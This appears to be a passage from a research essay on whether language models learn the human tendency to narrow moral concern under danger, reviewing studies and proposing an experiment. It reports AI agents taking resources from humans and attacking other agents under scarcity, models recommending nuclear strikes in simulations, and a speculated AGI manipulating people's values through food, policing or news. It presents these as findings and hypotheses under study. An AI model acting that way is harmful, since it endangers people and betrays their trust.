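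Byrnes prefers an AGI that wants to find out the truth and tell people, even when it annoys them. He thinks an AGI that wanted people's immediate approval would flatter them, and one that wanted their eventual approval would brainwash them. On the conditional account, an AI might be able to change people's values without persuading them. If it managed food supplies, policing or news, it could change how safe people felt, and their values might follow. It could make its users more tolerant by making them secure, or more obedient by keeping them afraid, and in either case they might sincerely approve of the result.

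Byrnes calls this difficulty the "value drift dilemma". If developers lock in some current values, such as the belief that torture is wrong, they prevent moral growth and may build something that breaks when the world changes. If they lock in nothing, they can't predict what the AI will eventually want. Byrnes leans towards leaving values open, because human societies already do, and hopes that an AGI would use its foresight to protect the values it cared about. But such societies have also followed the exclusivist branch, and an AI that drifted in that direction might be far harder to bring back.

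## Do language models learn the conditional response from text?

An AI without human moral instincts might still learn how morals change with conditions by reading the moral judgments people made in good times and bad. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, are the obvious candidates because they learn by predicting the next word in huge amounts of text, including old newspapers, letters and novels.

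A model that had learned the link between danger and narrower moral concern might only predict that frightened people will exclude strangers, or it might also show the same pattern in its own decisions. Many studies ask a model to answer as a particular person, which makes the two hard to tell apart. None of the studies below varies only danger or security and then measures how widely the model extends moral concern, so their evidence is indirect.

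### Models trained on old text

In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) took two sizes of Llama 3, a modern model from Meta, and further trained a separate copy of each on text from each century from the 13th to the 21st, which gave 18 models. They compared the centuries using about 5,100 questions. Answers about worldviews, such as whether a scientific discovery is evidence of God's purpose, generally differed more the further apart the centuries were. Answers about moral foundations such as harm, fairness and loyalty barely differed.

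Qiu and colleagues suggest that basic morality has been fairly stable. But Llama 3 was trained on the modern internet before any medieval text, and the researchers also used a modern model to clean the old texts and translate them into modern English. One 13th-century model, asked about God and the king, answered that "in many monarchies" people think God appoints the king, which sounds more like an encyclopedia than a medieval subject. The researchers concede that their models had limited ability to reflect historical values.

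Qiu and colleagues also tested whether an AI could anticipate moral change by extending past trends. With the best training method, models that followed each century's values scored up to 31.7 out of 45 for closeness to later values, while models trained on an extrapolated trend scored at most 31.3. They call these results exploratory, but the conditional account gives a reason to expect little from extrapolation, because a trend line leaves out the conditions that, on this account, cause values to change. For example, a line through Gallup's polls up to 2022 would have missed the later fall in support for same-sex marriage.

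Asking a modern model to write like someone from the past doesn't remove what it learned from later text. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) found that such prompts did not produce convincing results. Researchers have therefore begun to train models from scratch only on old text. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained a model on 54 billion tokens, or fragments of words, from before 1913. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, presented a larger one trained on English text from before 1931.

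In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) gave talkie and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 twelve unfinished sentences adapted from old survey questions, on subjects such as contraception, the death penalty and married women's work. The models took opposite sides on ten. Talkie completed the sentence about marriage between people of different races with "unsuccessful, because differences of race are hostile to harmony in marriage". Most of the Americans Gallup polled in 1958 would have agreed, and talkie gave this answer without its creators having to build in any instinct about outsiders.

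Yakura and colleagues chose contested questions, so ten out of twelve exaggerates how much the models differ in general. Talkie's side matched the majority in the oldest available Gallup poll on only five of eight questions, and random guessing would match at least five about 36% of the time. The polls date from 1936 or later, so public opinion may have changed by then. Published writers were also never a representative sample of the public, and *Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark for models that represent the past, makes the same point about the written record.

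Talkie doesn't represent a single year. The history newsletter Res Obscura's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* reports that talkie, when asked who the American president was, sometimes named Herbert Hoover and once named James Buchanan, with Lincoln expected to succeed him. This makes talkie a poor stand-in for the public of 1930, but its training text covers the range of conditions needed to learn the rule, from slumps and wars to long periods of peace.

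Prejudice in these models can depend heavily on the subject of the prompt. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes Polish models trained on text from before 1918. Given the phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia", the smaller of two models produced the period's stereotype of a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness, and the larger produced alarming, made-up population figures. Given a neutral news opening, the larger model wrote a birth notice. These are single samples, but the prejudice looks like something the models learned to associate with the topic, and there is no sign that it was related to danger.

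The period models give verdicts without being asked to play a role, so the verdicts are the models' own, although they are only words. The verdicts show that text carries a great deal of cultural content. Comparing talkie with GPT-5.5 can't show whether text also carries the conditional rule, because 1930 and 2026 differ in culture as well as in safety and wealth.

### "We are" and "They are"

For *Generative Language Models Exhibit Social Identity Biases* (2023), Tiancheng Hu and colleagues had 56 models complete sentences that began "We are" or "They are". Nearly all the base models, which have only learned to predict text, favoured "we" and disparaged "they" in their completions. So did some of the models trained further to follow instructions.

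Other tests have a model describe human bias. In *Language Models Predict Empathy Gaps Between Social In-groups and Out-groups* (2025), Llama-3.1-8B took the viewpoint of an observer and predicted how strongly another person felt an emotion. It predicted stronger feelings when the two shared a race, nationality or religion. This is a fair description of how people often respond, and it doesn't show that the model would treat outsiders worse.

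*When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (2026) comes closer to testing conduct. It uses AI agents, models that take actions as well as answer questions, in an experiment with meaningless groups like those that Buchanan and Powell cite for people. The agents divide resources between a member of their own group and a member of the other, which may consist of humans. Their bias toward their own group depends on whom they believe they are dealing with. This bears on whom an AI would treat as its own side, but the experiment only labels some participants as outsiders and doesn't make the world more dangerous.

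*Inducing anxiety in large language models can induce bias* (2023) comes closest to testing a threat cue. Coda-Forno, Witte and colleagues gave models text meant to induce anxiety, then ran a standard test of racism, ageism and other biases. Bias rose, and it rose more after more anxious text. So the models' own answers changed in the direction that the conditional account predicts for people. But anxious text is a cue about mood, not threat, and a biased answer about an old person is different from denying moral standing to foreigners. The models are also more than three years old. A newer study, *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), varies features known to change human judgments, such as closeness to the victim and emotional vividness, but danger and scarcity are not among the kinds it lists.

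### Answering surveys for rich and poor countries

Inglehart's link between security and tolerance should be easy for a model to learn, since many books and articles discuss it. Researchers often ask models to answer the World Values Survey as someone from a particular country. *EthosGPT* (2025), for example, uses ten of its questions, including some from the scale from survival to self-expression values. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (2026) includes questions about immigrant neighbours and trust in people of other nationalities.

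A model could reproduce the correlation between security and tolerance, giving tolerant answers for Sweden and intolerant ones for a poor country, just by recalling what Swedes think, without having learned that security matters. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) surveys how researchers check such simulations and lists a 2025 study by Gonzalez-Bonorino, Capra and Pantoja. That study had models play the ultimatum game as members of small-scale societies and compared their offers with those anthropologists had recorded. It has the same problem, because those records have been in print for years and may have been in the models' training data.

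Simulations are probably also least accurate where the test most needs them. In *Which Humans?*, Mohammad Atari, Joseph Henrich and colleagues found that a model's answers resembled people's less the further a population was culturally from rich Western societies, with a correlation of −0.70.

The best evidence that models have learned something like the conditional response comes from a trust game, in which one player decides how much money to give another, who may return some. In *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (2025), two models, one of them Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, played as people of different backgrounds. In both, trust rose with the simulated person's social class and education. But this only shows how the models describe people, and class and education are rough signs of security, so attending university could explain the pattern as easily as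 being safe. A better test would describe an invented country's income, crime and child mortality to a model, and change one of these at a time.

### Agents that can run out of resources

Simulations of scarcity measure what agents do, but only in scenarios that researchers wrote. *Survival at Any Cost?* (2025) gave 11 models scarce, moderate or abundant resources and let them share fairly, cooperate or take something that humans needed. Many models behaved less ethically when resources were scarce, while some behaved well or badly at every resource level.

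In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), agents moved around a simulated landscape gathering energy. Only some models attacked other agents, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and attacks were most frequent under extreme scarcity. These differences suggest that the further training each developer gives its models matters a lot. The models learned from much the same books and websites, so they should have responded more alike if text alone had taught them all the same human response to scarcity.

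Agents may behave differently under scarcity without any change in their morals. An agent prompted to survive has more reason to take food when food is short. Haushofer objected to Baumard on the same grounds, arguing that people with the same preferences can behave differently when their budget changes. Incentives cause a similar problem in *The Energy Society* (2026), where every word an agent produces uses up the budget that keeps it running. Agents sometimes gave self-serving recommendations when they competed as individuals, but competition had also changed which behavior was rewarded. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025), prompts made agents altruistic or selfish before the simulation began, so the study mainly measures which kind survives. Some altruists starved in a rich environment because they harvested too little.

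The language of a prompt can change a model's response even when the conditions it describes stay the same. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) had Anthropic's models decide whether a simulated state should use nuclear weapons against a rival that had none. When the state was desperate, Opus launched in 90% of runs in English and 43% in Japanese. When the state was dominant, Sonnet launched in 40% of English runs and never in Japanese. Japanese writing about Hiroshima is one plausible reason for the difference. In the terms used for Buchanan and Powell, the prompt's language changed the culture, *k*, while the conditions, *c*, stayed the same.

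### The effect of written principles

Anthropic trains its Claude models on a document it calls a constitution, and OpenAI has a Model Spec that sets out how its models should behave. None of the studies above compares the same model before and after such training, so they can't show how it affects a model's response to threat. Hu's comparison of base and instruction-following models suggests that further training can reduce bias, but the comparison covers many kinds of training at once.

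Training could make a model judge outsiders the same way in a famine as in a boom. *The Greatest Good Benchmark* (2025) partly fits this. Most of the models it tested agreed more strongly than ordinary people that everyone's welfare counts equally, and small models agreed most. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), models judged patients' responsibility for their condition much as people do, but would not use those judgments to allocate scarce medical resources.

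Training could also hide the response. GPT-5.5 avoided taking a side in 94 of the 300 answers that Yakura and colleagues first collected, so they had to restrict its choices to get a verdict. A model might therefore seem unaffected by danger on a questionnaire even though danger would change its decisions as an agent. Anthropic had presumably trained its models on its principles before the nuclear simulation, and Opus still launched in most of the desperate English runs.

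### An experiment that would test it directly

Suppose a donor sends 100 sacks of grain to a fictional settlement, to be divided between two equally hungry families, one from the settlement and one from a village that has never harmed it. Researchers would write eight versions of this story, varying whether the settlement is short of food, whether raiders from elsewhere have attacked it, and whether disease is common. *From Blueprint to Reality* (2026) used eight versions in this way to study trust and cooperation, and gave the same text to models and to 20 older adults.

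The gift and the families' needs are the same in every version, so an impartial judge would always give each family 50 sacks. If a model gives the outsiders 50 when the settlement is safe and 35 after a raid, its concern has narrowed, and its own budget can't explain the change. Replacing the second family with former enemies or distant foreigners would show how far its concern extends. Researchers should also ask the model whether robbing the outsiders would be wrong, since people can favour their own side and still respect other people's rights.

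Each model would do the task twice, once predicting how the settlers would divide the grain and once dividing it by its own judgment.

| Does danger change the prediction? | Does danger change the model's own division? | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | The model has not learned the link |
| Yes | No | It can describe the link but doesn't follow it |
| Yes | Yes | It has learned the link and its own judgments follow it |
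| No | Yes | The prompt changes its behaviour for some other reason |

The main risk is that models will mimic a prompt's narrator. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review, describes models that fit their moral reasons to the political identity a prompt suggests, and they might do the same with a frightened narrator. The prompts should therefore report raids and harvests as plain figures, and a control version should contain bad news that poses no danger, such as a lost lawsuit. Researchers could also change a model's internal representations directly instead of describing a threat in words. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) did this for states such as calm and desperation in nine small models, and all nine responded in the expected direction, but it didn't measure moral concern.

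Threat often shifts people's responses by only 0.1 or 0.2 standard deviations. Detecting a difference of 0.2 reliably takes about 390 independent answers in each version. Repeated answers to one prompt aren't independent, so the experiment would need hundreds of differently worded stories. A model whose answers shifted by two standard deviations would have learned an exaggerated version of the human response.

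Talkie would be a good subject for comparing old and modern text because talkie-lm's *talkie 13b* page offers a twin model trained on modern text, with the same architecture and amount of training computation. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), a classical Chinese model, could show whether the response appears in another literature. A developer could measure the effect of written principles by running the experiment on one model before and after training it on them.

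A last step would be to test whether the response came from reading about danger. Researchers could train two small models from scratch, one on a collection of old text and one on the same collection with everything about war, famine and epidemics removed. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* puts the commercial price of training its own small model, on books from 1880 to 1914, at about $1,440, so this is affordable. If only the model trained on the full collection gave outsiders less after a raid, it would have learned this from what people wrote about danger. If both did, the filter may have missed too many passages about danger, since books on other subjects can also mention war.
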